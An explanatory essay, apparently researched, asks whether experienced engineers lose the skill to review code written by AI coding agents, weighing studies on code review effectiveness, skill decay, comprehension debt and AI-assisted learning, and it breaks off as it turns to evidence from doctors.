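# Do Experienced Engineers Lose the Judgment Needed to Review AI-Written Software?

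## What is the argument about experienced engineers and AI-written code?

In code review, someone reads a proposed change to a piece of software and decides whether to accept it. Software companies and volunteer projects use it alongside automatic tests to catch faults. Until recently, one person wrote the change and another reviewed it. Now the change is often written by a coding agent, an AI system that carries out a programming task over many steps and submits the result. A senior engineer, meaning an experienced engineer whom a company trusts to make design decisions and approve other people's changes, then reviews it. Some engineers argue that the ability to judge code comes from years of writing it, and that it will fade in people who only read what machines produce, just as more software comes to depend on their judgment.

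### From request to running system

In an invented but ordinary case, an online shop takes card payments by sending messages to a bank's computer. Sometimes the bank's computer is slow, no answer comes back, and the customer sees an error page. A manager asks for a fix that tries again if the bank has not answered within ten seconds.

An engineer gives the request to a coding agent. The agent searches the shop's code (the written instructions that make up the program), finds the part that contacts the bank, adds a dozen lines, and runs the program to check that it works. It then submits a pull request, which is a proposed change for review that shows the lines to remove, the lines to add and a short description. The change does not affect customers yet.

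Automated tests run next. A test is a small program that gives the software a known input and compares the output with the answer the test's author expected. Here, one test simulates a bank that ignores the first message and accepts the second. The payment goes through, so the test passes. Tests are fast and very good at catching when something that used to work has broken. But a test covers only the situations its author thought of, and if the agent wrote both the test and the code, both can contain the same misunderstanding. Other tools scan the changed code for familiar mistakes, such as a password left in it, but miss mistakes that have no recognizable pattern.

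Some companies add an AI reviewer, which reads the proposed change and reports problems in it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that an automated reviewer using Claude, the company's AI model, checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they can be added to the company's code. An AI reviewer can reason about cases that no test covers, but it works from the code and whatever documents it can reach, and it may have no access to what the bank told the shop's staff on the phone last year.

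A person then reads the pull request, and the invented change has a serious fault. The simulated bank in the test lost the first message, but a real bank may receive that message, charge the card, and lose only the reply. The shop then tries again and the customer pays twice. Every added line matches the description, so a reviewer who only compares the two will find nothing wrong. To catch the fault, the reviewer has to think of the lost reply, which appears nowhere on the screen. Someone who has spent a weekend refunding double charges will think of it at once and ask for the usual fix, a unique number on each payment that lets the bank recognize a repeat.

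If the reviewer approves, someone merges the change into the shop's official copy of the program. The shop then deploys that copy, installing it on the computers that serve customers. Careful companies deploy to a few customers first and watch for errors. Double charges raise no error, though, because the bank accepts both payments, so the first sign of trouble is a complaint some days later. Engineers call a fault that passes every check and reaches the running system an escaped defect.

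AI-written code can go from request to live product very quickly. Fortune (2026) reported in February that engineers at Spotify could ask an AI for a fix from their phones while commuting, and merge the finished work into the live product before they reached the office. Fewer people may also check the code than the word "review" suggests. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined public projects on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code. For 40.1% of the pull requests written by agents, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had set the agent to work. The comparable share for human-written pull requests was 21.5%.

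### What a senior engineer adds

Engineering judgment is the ability to tell whether a change is correct, safe and well designed, including effects that aren't visible in the change itself. The double charge is a correctness problem, but a senior engineer would probably raise other concerns about the same dozen lines. The shop's warehouse may send a parcel each time a payment confirmation arrives, so a repeated payment would also send a second parcel, and the code that does this is in files the agent never touched. Other parts of the shop also send messages to outside computers, so perhaps the retry belongs in one shared place instead of the payment code. The request itself may also be a mistake. If the bank is slow because the shop sends it too many messages at busy hours, sending each message twice will make the problem worse, and the shop needs a different change.

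Faults like these can look like good work. A security engineer quoted by Anthropic (2025) called one of Claude's proposals "really smart in the dangerous way", the sort of thing a gifted beginner might suggest.

Engineers use much of this judgment before there is any code to review. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 developers with at least three years' professional experience work with agents, and surveyed 99 more, between August and October 2025. Eleven of the 13 controlled the design, mostly by writing the plan themselves or correcting the agent's draft. Nine had an agent write code within their own area of expertise, and all nine carefully reviewed every change it made. Three others were doing unfamiliar work. They did not necessarily read the code, but they monitored the agent's decisions and how the program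 behaved when it ran. The sample is small and each observation lasted 45 minutes, but the developers who reviewed every change were working in areas they knew well, so engineers who lose expertise may also read less of the code.

Besides catching faults, review spreads knowledge of the system through the team, so an engineer who reads a change properly can repair it later. When nobody reads changes properly, the team accumulates comprehension debt, the gap between the code a system contains and the code that someone understands. Agarwal and colleagues point out that agents widen this gap. A human author can explain why a line is there, but with an agent's code there may never have been a person who knew. The reviewer then has to work out what the code was meant to do before checking whether it does it.

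### How much code AI writes

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic counts lines that reached its production code and can be traced to Claude. Its leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* warns that such percentages can change a good deal depending on what is counted, such as commands that an engineer runs once and throws away. Google gave a figure of 75% in April 2026, up from 25% in October 2024. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that this is the share of new code that AI generates and human developers then review.

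The share looks much lower elsewhere. In the first quarter of 2026, DX, which sells measurements of developer productivity, asked developers at more than 500 organizations how much of their merged code they believed AI had written. The average was about 30%. These are guesses, while Anthropic traces lines, so the two numbers don't measure quite the same thing. But the difference is large enough to matter, because an engineer at an AI company may go months without writing a line, while a typical developer in the DX survey estimated that they still wrote most of what they merged. Any harm from lack of practice should show up first, and most strongly, among the heaviest users of AI.

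### The argument, step by step

Nobody owns the argument, and different writers stress different parts of it. Put together, it runs like this:

1. Expert review catches faults that tests, other tools and less experienced readers miss.
2. The skill behind expert review needs practice, and much of that practice comes from writing and repairing code oneself.
3. Engineers who rely on AI get less of that practice, so their skill declines.
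4. Engineers who grow used to AI-written code that mostly works also look at it less carefully.
5. Meanwhile the volume of code rises faster than the number of people qualified to review it.
6. Nothing else catches what the experts now let through.
7. So more faults reach running systems, and software becomes less reliable.

Working engineers defend the second premise with the most feeling. Ekrem (2026) states it in the title of *If you stop writing code, you also get worse at reviewing it* and says that every engineer would have agreed with it before 2022. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Skill Decay*, explains that engineers used to get practice at trying out approaches, debugging, and reading a lot of code because writing a program required it, and that an agent can skip much of that work. Malouf (2026), in *Stack Underflow*, asks, "how can I manage what I'm forgetting how to do myself?" These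 personal accounts from people who know the work show that the worry is sincere and common enough to take seriously, but they include no measurements.

Anthropic uses the term "paradox of supervision" for the worry that supervising AI requires skills that relying on AI may weaken. Aviation researchers have studied a similar problem for decades in pilots who monitor automatic systems. *The Ladder is Missing Rungs* (Allan, 2026) uses nearly the same phrase, "supervision paradox", for the related problem of junior engineers who rely on AI and never build the skills. Skill decay is a different process, in which people lose an ability they once had because they don't practice it enough, and a company could suffer from either problem without the other.

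The argument needs premises 1 and 6. If expert review never caught much, little is lost when it weakens, and if something else catches the same faults, the loss does no harm. Premises 2 and 3 support the conclusion together, while 4 and 5 each support it separately. Proving that senior engineers keep their skills would therefore answer the question about judgment, but it would not show that the software is safe.

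The argument also makes an assumption missing from the list, that AI-written code doesn't have few enough faults to offset weaker checking and greater volume. The number of defects that escape in a month is N × f × (1 − c), where N is the number of changes, f is the average number of faults per change before checking, and c is the share of those faults that all the checks together catch. Suppose a company makes 100 changes a month with an average of one fault in every five changes, and its checks catch 60% of the faults. Eight faults escape. If agents raise the number of changes to 400 and the checks catch only 50% of the faults, 40 escape, provided agents make mistakes as often as people did. If agents instead averaged one fault in every 25 changes, only eight would escape, despite the weaker checking and four times as many changes. Studying engineers can't establish whether the assumption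 holds, because that depends on the agents' fault rate.

### Skill, attention and capacity

If the double charge described earlier got through review, at least three quite different explanations could account for why the person who should have stopped it didn't.

In one, the reviewer reads every line carefully but never considers that a reply could be lost, which is a failure of skill. The reviewer may once have noticed this possibility and no longer does, which is skill decay. Or the reviewer's general ability may be intact, but this system has become unfamiliar because agents wrote most of it and nobody has read it closely. That is comprehension debt, and it can make even an excellent engineer miss the problem.

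In another scenario, the reviewer understands lost replies but only glances at the change before approving it, because the agent's last forty changes were fine. Review depth, the attention a reviewer gives to a change, has dropped. Psychologists and engineers use several terms for the ways this happens. Habituation is a decline in scrutiny with repeated exposure to the same kind of work. Automation complacency is checking an automated system too little because it is usually right. Automation bias is following a machine's advice against other evidence, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when an engineer approves a change because the AI reviewer raised no objection.

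A reviewer may also have the skill and willingness to check the code but not the time. Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, said in January 2026 that he had shipped 27 pull requests one day and 22 the next, all written by Claude. Reviewing 27 pull requests in an eight-hour day would leave less than 18 minutes for each, even if the reviewer did nothing else. This shortage of time would occur even if reviewers had lost none of their skill or suspicion.

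Lost skill, lapsed attention and a shortage of review capacity look alike from outside, because in each case a reviewer approves a change and a complaint follows. But they need different remedies. Lost skill calls for practice, such as regular work without AI. Lapsed attention calls for a different way of reviewing, such as asking reviewers to write down what might go wrong before they open the change. A shortage of capacity calls for more reviewers, fewer changes, or a rule about which changes need an expert. The wrong remedy can do harm. For example, if reviewers are overloaded, sending them off to practise one day a week makes the overload worse.

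A company that starts out short of time for code review could end up short of skilled reviewers, according to a theory by Agarwal and colleagues. They built the theory from a sample of 3,100 blog articles and online discussions by practitioners, and it treats reviewers' workload, the depth of their reviews and their skill as separate quantities. In this account, a heavier workload makes reviewers skim, so they learn less from what they read. They also understand less of the system, which makes the next review harder. The theory describes what practitioners believe, and Agarwal and colleagues offer it for testing.

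Two rival views reject the argument at different points. One is that judgment is moving to a higher level, where engineers decide on goals and designs and no longer need to read every line, much as earlier programmers stopped managing memory by hand. On this view, the skill described in premise 2 may well fade, but it will not be the skill that matters. The other is that premise 6 is false and machines will take over the check entirely.

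## How much do experienced reviewers catch?

The argument assumes that expert reviewers catch faults that tests, other tools and less experienced readers miss. To measure this, researchers need to know how many faults the reviewers found and how many there were to find. The first number is in the review record, but the second is much harder to get because nobody knows about a fault until someone finds it. Some researchers wait to see which faults turn up in later testing and use. Others sort reviewers' comments, or compare the parts of a program that got a lot of review with those that got little.

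### Formal inspection at IBM

The most favorable figures are also the oldest. They come from *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976), which described a method that IBM teams had used for about three years. Four people usually took part: a trained moderator, the program's designer, the programmer who wrote the code, and a tester. Each studied the material alone. Then they met, and one of them talked through the work, covering every piece of logic at least once, while the others used checklists to look for errors. They noted each error without trying to solve it. Sessions lasted two hours at most, because teams found fewer errors after that.

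Fagan measured an inspection by the percentage of a product's existing errors that it found. In practice, the total includes only errors that someone eventually found. At Aetna, an insurance company, two programmers wrote a program of 4,439 statements. Inspections of its design and code found 38 errors per thousand statements. Later testing found another eight per thousand, and no more appeared in acceptance testing or six months of use, so the inspections had caught 82% of the known errors. In a separate systems programming project, inspections caught about two thirds of the errors reported during development. Fagan warned that such results depend on many factors and don't represent every situation.

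About half of the errors that inspectors found at Aetna were logic errors, and most of those were missing logic. That is encouraging, since missing logic is hard to see by reading what is there. But Fagan's inspectors had much more to go on than an engineer reading a pull request alone. The designer and the programmer were in the room and could explain what the code was for, and Fagan suggested inviting the programmers of connected code as well. Some of the 82% also came from inspecting the design before any code existed.

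### What reviewers write in an ordinary review

By 2012, many Microsoft teams reviewed code with a tool that let people comment on changes from their desks. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) watched and interviewed 17 people who used it, classified 570 review comments, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. In each group, 44% gave finding defects as their top reason for reviewing. But only 14% of the comments concerned defects, while 29% suggested improvements such as making code more readable or deleting unused parts. Of the 78 comments about defects, 65 concerned logic, mostly simple slips such as an overlooked special case, and six concerned high-level problems.

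Comment counts don't measure the share of faults that reviewers catch, because reviewers who caught every fault would still write few comments about defects if the code had few. Bacchelli and Bird considered this kind of explanation but thought it more likely that reviewers often don't understand a change well enough to find its deeper faults. Their interviewees said the main difficulty of review was understanding the change, and some complained about colleagues who remarked on formatting and missed real mistakes. Bacchelli and Bird concluded that relying on review for quality assurance "may be fraught."

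In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009) studied nine reviews at a company that makes engineering-design software and 23 by university students. Excluding false alarms, 77% of the company's findings and 85% of the students' concerned how easy the code would be to understand and change, and only the rest could make the program fail.

The company's reviewers raised 388 issues, and about a fifth of them could cause a failure. That is a small share, but it amounts to roughly nine such issues per review, which is a respectable number. The changes were big, each taking 10 to 150 hours of work, and the programmer had already run the new features to check that they worked. So the reviewers were finding real faults that the programmer's quick testing had missed. It is unknown how many they overlooked.

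Review findings about code clarity and structure have value too. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment with two systems that did the same job, one less well structured than the other. Adding a feature to the messier system took 28% longer, and fixing errors took 36% longer. A reviewer who insists on clear code may not prevent a failure soon, but gives the next reader a better chance of noticing a defect.

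### Does reviewed code fail less often?

In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) studied three large open-source projects, the largest being Qt, a toolkit for building applications. They counted the defects that developers fixed in each component in the six months after a release, then used a statistical model to relate that count to the amount of review, controlling for other factors such as the component's size and earlier defects. They estimated up to two extra defects in components where many changes had skipped review, and up to five where changes went through review but few people took part. The estimate of five was for components of Qt 5.0.0 in which at least 84% of the changes had been approved only by their own authors.

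In the same work, 90% of all Qt 5.0.0 components had every change reviewed, so the fact that 87% of the components with later defects did too doesn't by itself show that review is ineffective. By the published counts, 18% of the fully reviewed components had a later defect, against 23% of the rest, a difference that McIntosh and colleagues found was not statistically significant. In the next release, Qt 5.1.0, the shares were 11% and 35%, and that difference was significant.

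Even if less reviewed code fails much more often, the lack of review may not be the cause. Some of the least reviewed code in Qt 5.0.0 came from an area for new work where review rules were lax, and new code may fail more often whether or not anyone reviews it.

Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, reexamined the Qt data and then applied the same method to Google's Chrome browser. The apparent effect of review changed from release to release and depended heavily on which other measures they included. Models without review measures fitted the data as well or better. They then used a Bayesian network, which maps direct dependencies between measures, and found no direct link between review and later defects. Changes that nobody discussed tended to be in files with a history of defects, and such files tended to have more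 defects later. They discussed the results with McIntosh, who thought that review measures were unlikely to explain more than the traditional measures do.

These projects don't prove that more review activity means fewer failures, which seriously weakens the statistical case for review. They are weaker evidence against review itself. The number of comments on a change is a crude measure of whether anyone understood it, since a reviewer can understand a change fully and have nothing to add. Chrome also requires review of every change, so its data contain no unreviewed code for comparison.

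### What a reviewer must know to see the double charge

The invented online shop from the previous section helps show what catching a deep fault involves. At least three different events can cause the shop's program to send a payment twice.

| What happened | What the shop's program sees | Has the bank charged the card? | Result of trying again |
|---|---|---|---|
| The message never reached the bank | No answer after ten seconds | No | The customer pays once |
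| The bank took the payment, but its reply got lost | No answer after ten seconds | Yes | The customer pays twice |
| The bank is slow and still working | No answer after ten seconds | Not yet, but it will | The customer pays twice |

The program can't tell these cases apart, and the agent's test simulates only the first.

To suspect a problem, a reviewer needs to know that a computer may have carried out a request even if it never replied. Engineers learn this from building or repairing almost any system in which computers exchange messages. Someone who has never seen the shop's code could therefore know to ask what happens if the first payment went through.

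To answer that question, a reviewer has to know this shop and this bank. The bank may already recognize repeated payments and ignore them, which would make the change safe, but it may do so for only a few minutes. If the bank regularly takes twelve seconds to answer on busy evenings, the third case in the table will happen regularly. None of this information is in the changed lines, and some of it may not be written down anywhere.

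Even if the reviewer asks for the usual fix, a unique number on each payment, and the agent adds one, the change can still be wrong. If the program creates a new number for each attempt, the bank treats the two messages as separate payments. The program has to create the number once, before the first attempt, and reuse it for the second. It should also save the number so that a crash between the two attempts doesn't lose it. The right and wrong versions may differ only in the position of one line, and both will pass a test that checks whether each message has a number.

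*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes experiments with code that looks reasonable but breaks a rule of the business it serves. In one case, the code marked an aircraft as due for maintenance only once it had reached its limits on both flying hours and flight cycles, when reaching either limit should have been enough. An AI reviewer caught all five textbook errors in every run, but its success on faults that broke a business rule ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how many clues the code contained. The experiments did not test people, but an engineer who doesn't know the maintenance rule also has little basis for spotting the fault, even with years of programming experience.

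### General experience and knowledge of the system

An "experienced reviewer" can be an engineer who has seen many systems fail and knows how they tend to fail, or one who knows the system under review, including why people built it as they did. Senior engineers often have both kinds of experience, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes to their reviews.

Programmers consider familiarity with the code very important in review. In Bacchelli and Bird's survey, 91% said that unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82% said that reviewers who know the files give different feedback, which they described as deeper and more likely to identify subtle defects. Many open-source reviewers have this familiarity. *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects* found that reviewers are experts who concentrate on changes in their own area. Results from such projects therefore mostly describe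 people reviewing code they know, and may overstate how much reviewers catch where changes go to whoever is free.

Survey answers are opinions, and reviewers who know the code may simply feel more perceptive. Mäntylä and Lassenius instead compared the recorded findings of professionals and students. About 20% of the problems the professionals found could cause a failure, compared with 13% of the students', and the professionals raised more design problems. But the professionals were working on products of more than a million lines that their own teams maintained, while the students read an average of 188 lines from a course exercise. The groups therefore differed in experience, familiarity with the code and program size, and Mäntylä and Lassenius attribute the difference in design findings largely to the size and complexity of the company's software.

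There is better evidence that reviewers can't detect many faults without knowing the system. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on bugs from public projects and from one large company's private code. Far more of the company's bugs than the public projects' bugs could not be inferred from the changed lines alone, and the AI reviewers did much worse on the company's code, partly for this reason. A human reviewer who knew only the changed lines would face the same obstacle.

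Knowledge of the system probably matters more than general experience for catching faults like these, though the evidence is thin. A proper test would plant faults in a set of changes and give them to veterans and newer engineers, with half of each group already familiar with the system. None of the studies above did this. The answer would matter for the argument about AI because general coding practice does little to reduce comprehension debt. An engineer who has lost track of a system that agents rewrote needs to spend time reading and repairing that system.

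### How strong was the check before AI?

No published experiment appears to have given professional engineers AI-written changes with known faults and counted how many they caught. The collection by Yang and colleagues comes close in one respect, because it separates bugs that people caught during review from bugs they missed. But it can't be used to estimate how often reviewers catch bugs, because the researchers chose to include 500 of each kind in the public part, and the true proportion could be very different. The missed bugs do seem to have been harder to see, since the best AI reviewer also found fewer of them.

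Old results may not fully apply to AI-written code. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) compared 787,562 pairs of functions (small units of a program), each with one version written by a person and one written by an AI model from a description. The AI versions were about half as long and had different weaknesses. They contained more repetitive clutter, such as unused inputs. In the programming languages Python and Java, they also had more, and more severe, security problems, while in C the human code had more of the serious memory errors.

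Short, uniform code could be easier to review, or it could give a reviewer fewer hints that something is missing. The comparison doesn't show which, because automatic tools checked the code, and such tools would not detect a double charge. Most of the code also came from models now well behind the best. Claude Opus 4.8, a later model, still produced defects on about two thirds of 600 tasks, but the researchers had picked those tasks because they tended to cause trouble.

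For code that people wrote, the evidence gives the first premise modest support. Teams that inspected code formally, with its authors present and hours set aside, caught most of the errors that anyone ever found. Ordinary review was less effective. It caught real faults that authors had missed, but many of its findings were shallow or concerned tidiness, and nobody has established what share of faults it caught. It probably worked best when the reviewer knew the system well. Experts plausibly also catch more than less experienced readers, but the evidence is mainly programmers' own reports and comparisons that don't separate experience from other causes.

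The harm from declining judgment depends on how many faults reviewers caught to begin with. Suppose tests let 30 faults through each month. Reviewers who catch 60% of them allow 12 into the running system, and if their catch rate falls to 40%, that number rises to 18, an increase of half. If reviewers caught only 20% to begin with, 24 faults were already getting through, and halving the catch rate raises the total only to 27. Teams that relied on a few people who knew the system thoroughly therefore have the most to lose.

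## Does an engineer who stops writing code get worse at reviewing it?

An experienced engineer who lets agents write the code could get worse at reviewing it, either by losing skill or by losing track of the code as agents change it. No published study appears to have measured either loss in senior engineers over time. The argument that their reviewing gets worse relies on a plausible mechanism, engineers' self-reports, and measurements of people outside this group doing different work.

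### How writing code could train a reviewer

To catch the double charge in the hypothetical online shop, a reviewer has to remember, without being prompted, that a reply can get lost. Writing code is one way to learn this. An engineer who writes the retry by hand must decide how long to wait, what to do if no answer comes, and whether it is safe to send the message again. Some of those decisions turn out to be wrong, and the engineer has to trace the failure to its cause. After this happens enough times, seeing a retry reminds the engineer of a past failure.

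An engineer who receives a finished fix from an agent skips most of the reading involved in finding the bug. One engineer told Anthropic's researchers that much of what you read while hunting for a difficult bug doesn't help you fix it, but "this entire time you're building a model of how the system works."

This harms experienced reviewers only if their knowledge also fades when they stop using it. *Agents That Teach* (2026) holds that abilities deteriorate without practice. That is believable as a general rule, but different parts of a reviewer's knowledge probably fade at very different speeds. An engineer can forget the exact wording of a command in weeks, but may remember for decades that a reply can get lost, because that is more like a fact they have understood. Knowledge of how this shop's code communicates with this bank goes out of date whenever somebody changes the code, even if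 the engineer's memory is good.

Malouf, who has been coding for over a decade, took a programming test for fun and gave up because he couldn't write the solution, though he could have explained it and even taught it. He concluded that he had kept his high-level knowledge and that only the "muscles of execution" had withered. If he is right, that is fairly good news for code review, which depends more on high-level knowledge. But he didn't test whether he could find the fault in a broken program, so his judgment may have been weaker than he thought.

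### The guitarist who stops playing

Ekrem advises engineers to keep practicing, arguing that people accept the need for practice in every other field. He imagines the jazz guitarist John Scofield giving up the guitar, telling other musicians what to play, and asking for changes until the result was good enough for a record. Nobody would believe that this kept up Scofield's playing. He also imagines an author who stops writing and only comments on other people's prose, most of it produced by AI, and he expects that author's writing to decline steadily.

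These comparisons support less than his title claims. Scofield's playing would certainly suffer, but reviewing is closer to listening, and he might still hear wrong notes for the rest of his life. Editors and sports coaches often judge work they could no longer do themselves. Ekrem predicts that his author will write worse, but he doesn't argue that the author's editing will also decline, which is the prediction that matters for review.

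The comparison with a guitarist can be repaired, because a reviewer can't notice some faults in code, such as a missing check for a lost reply, the way a listener hears a wrong note. The reviewer has to imagine how the program ought to handle a lost reply, which is a good part of what its author should have done. If reviewing is partly composing, engineers who stop writing code could well get worse at reviewing it. But that is a claim about how people read code, and a comparison with a guitarist can't settle it.

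Ekrem also argues that engineers must keep solving problems, whatever happens to code. He thinks repeated use of AI teaches people that difficult things aren't worth trying. Experiments have tested a similar claim about effort.

### The loop in the Carnegie Mellon theory

Many engineers share Ekrem's worry. Agarwal and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built the causal theory mentioned earlier from such opinions and published it in July 2026. They collected 38,709 public documents (7,630 web articles and 31,079 Reddit discussions). They used a language model to discard those that had little to do with code review, kept only documents from 2025 and 2026, and drew a random sample of 3,100 from the rest.

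Language models labeled the claims in each document and attached a word-for-word quotation to every label. One copy of the model looked for ways AI might harm review, another looked for ways it might help, and a third labeled claims without focusing on either. This produced 4,838 labels. The researchers then grouped the labels into 26 factors and decided which factors affect which, mostly by hand. Nearly all of the 67 resulting links describe an increase in one factor raising or lowering another.

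In the theory, engineers who spend less time coding get worse at it, which makes them worse reviewers. Their colleagues then get less useful criticism of their own code, so they improve less as coders and eventually review less well too. This loop adds to the one described earlier, in which overloaded reviewers skim and learn less.

Some of the quotations behind these links concern a different problem. One practitioner asks, "How can you review what you do not yet know how to build?" "Not yet" describes a beginner, so the quotation isn't evidence about an engineer who built such systems for 15 years and then stopped.

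The theory also includes ways that engineers can get better at reviewing. Careful review builds skill, and AI that helps with reviews can too. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that AI doesn't determine the outcome, because much depends on how a team organizes its reviews.

A harmful feedback loop can still level off. Suppose heavy use of AI reduces a reviewer's skill by 10% of its original level, and each loss leads to another half as large. The losses are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, and never total more than 20%. If each loss instead led to another just as large, the decline would continue until little skill was left. The theory gives the direction of each link but not its strength, so it isn't enough to determine which case applies.

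Agarwal and colleagues propose all this but test none of it. They warn that their sources overrepresent outspoken early adopters and companies with something to sell, and that AI may have written some of the documents. Thousands of people making the same claim may also be repeating the same few popular essays.

### Code that nobody ever understood

An engineer can miss a fault without having lost any skill. In *Comprehension Debt*, Osmani (2026) retells a case from the researcher Margaret-Anne Storey. By the seventh week of a project, a team of students could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. Nobody on the team could explain the reasons for the design or how its parts were meant to fit together. The students didn't know their own program, since seven weeks is hardly long enough for programming ability to fade.

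Comprehension debt can grow even while a team is learning. Suppose the engineers understand 60,000 of the 100,000 lines in their system. Agents then add another 100,000 lines, and the engineers learn 20,000 of them. The engineers now understand 80,000 lines, but that is only 40% of the system, down from 60%, so the next change is more likely to touch code that none of them understands.

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, measured this kind of gap in 54 computer science students who each built a small web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe. Some used an agent that edited their files directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent's users finished faster and met more of the requirements. But although they could inspect each edit before accepting it, they scored more than 0.8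 standard deviations lower on questions about what their own code contained and how it worked, which researchers usually call a large difference.

The students then had to add features without the agent. Those who had used it did only slightly better than the others, although they started from better programs. Once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the starting program, they did worse than the others. The students had worked on their games for less than an hour, so this experiment shows people failing to build an understanding rather than losing one.

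In both groups, students who already knew more about web programming understood their code better, so general skill seems to help people understand a particular program. An engineer whose general skill has declined will probably take longer to understand a system that agents have rewritten.

An engineer who has lost general skill should review badly on every system, including those that people wrote, while an engineer with comprehension debt should review badly only on the neglected system and recover after studying it.

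### What engineers at Anthropic say about their own skills

In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Some worried about their ability to supervise the AI. One said, "I worry much more about the oversight and supervision problem" than about personal skill as such. This person thought fading skills would be a problem mainly because they would make it harder to use AI safely for the tasks that mattered.

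Others were relaxed about losing skills. One engineer admitted to losing some but said they "could come back if they ever needed to" and weren't needed now. Another had lost only minor abilities, such as making charts, and could still write critical code very well. A third rejected the idea of getting rusty because it assumes programming will one day return to the way it was before recent versions of Claude.

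The engineer who expects the skills to come back may be right, since people usually relearn things faster than they first learned them. But that works only if the engineer finds out in time that the skill is missing. Anyone who tries to write a program and can't will notice immediately, as Malouf did, but a reviewer who no longer thinks of the lost reply will approve the change within a few minutes and get no warning until a customer complains.

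The objection to the word "rusty" also misses part of the worry. Even if nobody has to write code by hand again, the loss matters as long as people still decide which changes to accept. If machines can safely take over that decision, the engineer is right, but the reason will be that machines are good reviewers.

Several people at Anthropic compared the change with earlier ones, when new programming languages took over chores such as managing memory. One said that most engineers lost their deep understanding of memory as a result, but software development continued. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a tool that manages memory follows fixed rules, so programmers seldom need to check its decisions. A coding agent works from a request that leaves much open. Osmani points out that turning even a detailed description into a program involves many decisions that aren't in the description.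 One of them is whether to reuse a payment number, and an engineer who works only with descriptions will not see it.

The interviews are limited evidence because Anthropic spoke to the first 53 people who responded, the answers were not anonymous, and the engineers' employer sells the tool. A bigger problem is that most of these engineers were describing their skills while they still got a fair amount of practice. In August 2025, more than half of those surveyed said they could fully hand over no more than a fifth of their work. By May 2026, Claude was writing over 80% of the code that the company merged.

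Surveys elsewhere find the same worry, though they too record opinions. One example is *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Jahan, Alam and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 137 software professionals in Bangladesh.

### Is reviewing good practice for reviewing?

If people learn to review by reviewing, engineers who work with agents might even improve, because they do more checking. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed professional engineers in October 2024 and again six months later. They found that 82% of respondents reported spending less time writing code, and that the balance of respondents' work had shifted toward checking it. The engineers also spent time directing the AI and correcting its output, which Vella and Blincoe call "supervisory engineering work."

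Agarwal and colleagues quote a practitioner who says that reviewing AI-written changes "develops a critical eye for subtle bugs." That seems likely for someone who reads closely. An engineer who examines hundreds of agent-written changes should learn the mistakes agents tend to make, which writing code by hand would not teach.

But practice works best when people find out what they got wrong, and reviewers often don't. An engineer who writes faulty code and runs it may see it fail within minutes. When a reviewer approves code that charges a customer twice, the complaint comes days later and may go to someone else, who fixes the fault without telling the reviewer. The reviewer then can't tell that approval from the correct ones. Reviewing therefore gives people good practice at spotting the faults they already catch, and much less at spotting the ones they miss.

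This suggests that engineers who stop writing code could end up in quite different positions. Someone who plans the work, runs the result and fixes the agent's mistakes still sees plenty of failures, while someone who only reads and approves the code sees few. Studies that measure only how much code people write will not distinguish between the two.

### Experiments on learning and effort

People in this debate often cite a 2026 experiment by Shen and Tamkin, published by Anthropic. They recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers, none of whom knew Trio, a code library for programs that must do other work while they wait. Everyone had to build two features with Trio, one group with an AI assistant that could supply the correct code on request and the other without it. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

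The engineers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and the others averaged 67%. The AI group finished the task about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding and explaining errors in code, the part of the quiz closest to review. Engineers without AI ran into more errors during the task and had to fix them on their own, and the researchers suspect that this is how they learned.

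The experiment measured how much people learned about Trio in about half an hour. *Agents That Teach* cites it as a sign that engineering skills are eroding, but it can't show that, because the participants had no knowledge of Trio to lose. Senior engineers also have to learn new things, however, and one who leaves every new tool to an agent stops adding to what they know. Over the years, fewer companies would use the systems they have experience with, so they could get worse at reviewing code without forgetting anything.

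Scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. The seven who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, while the four who relied on it to find and fix their errors averaged 24%. The groups are tiny and the participants chose their own approach, so the difference may reflect the people more than the method.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to Ekrem's point about effort. They ran three randomized experiments with 1,222 people. In the largest, participants worked on fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that the researchers removed without warning before the last three problems. Those who lost the assistant solved 71% of these last problems, compared with 77% for those who never had it. In a similar experiment on reading comprehension, the figures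 were 76% and 89%.

People don't forget fractions in 15 minutes, so lost skill can't explain the difference. Those with AI may have practiced less during the session, or they may have tried less hard once it was taken away. In two of the experiments they were significantly more likely to skip problems, even though there was no penalty for wrong answers. Most of the harm was among people who had asked the assistant for answers, while those who asked for hints did about as well as people without AI. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately, so they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours, let alone years.

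### Doctors, accountants and lawyers

Measurements of experienced professionals come from occupations other than software engineering. The best known is of endoscopists, doctors who use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Their work is somewhat like code review because both involve an expert searching mostly normal material for an occasional fault.

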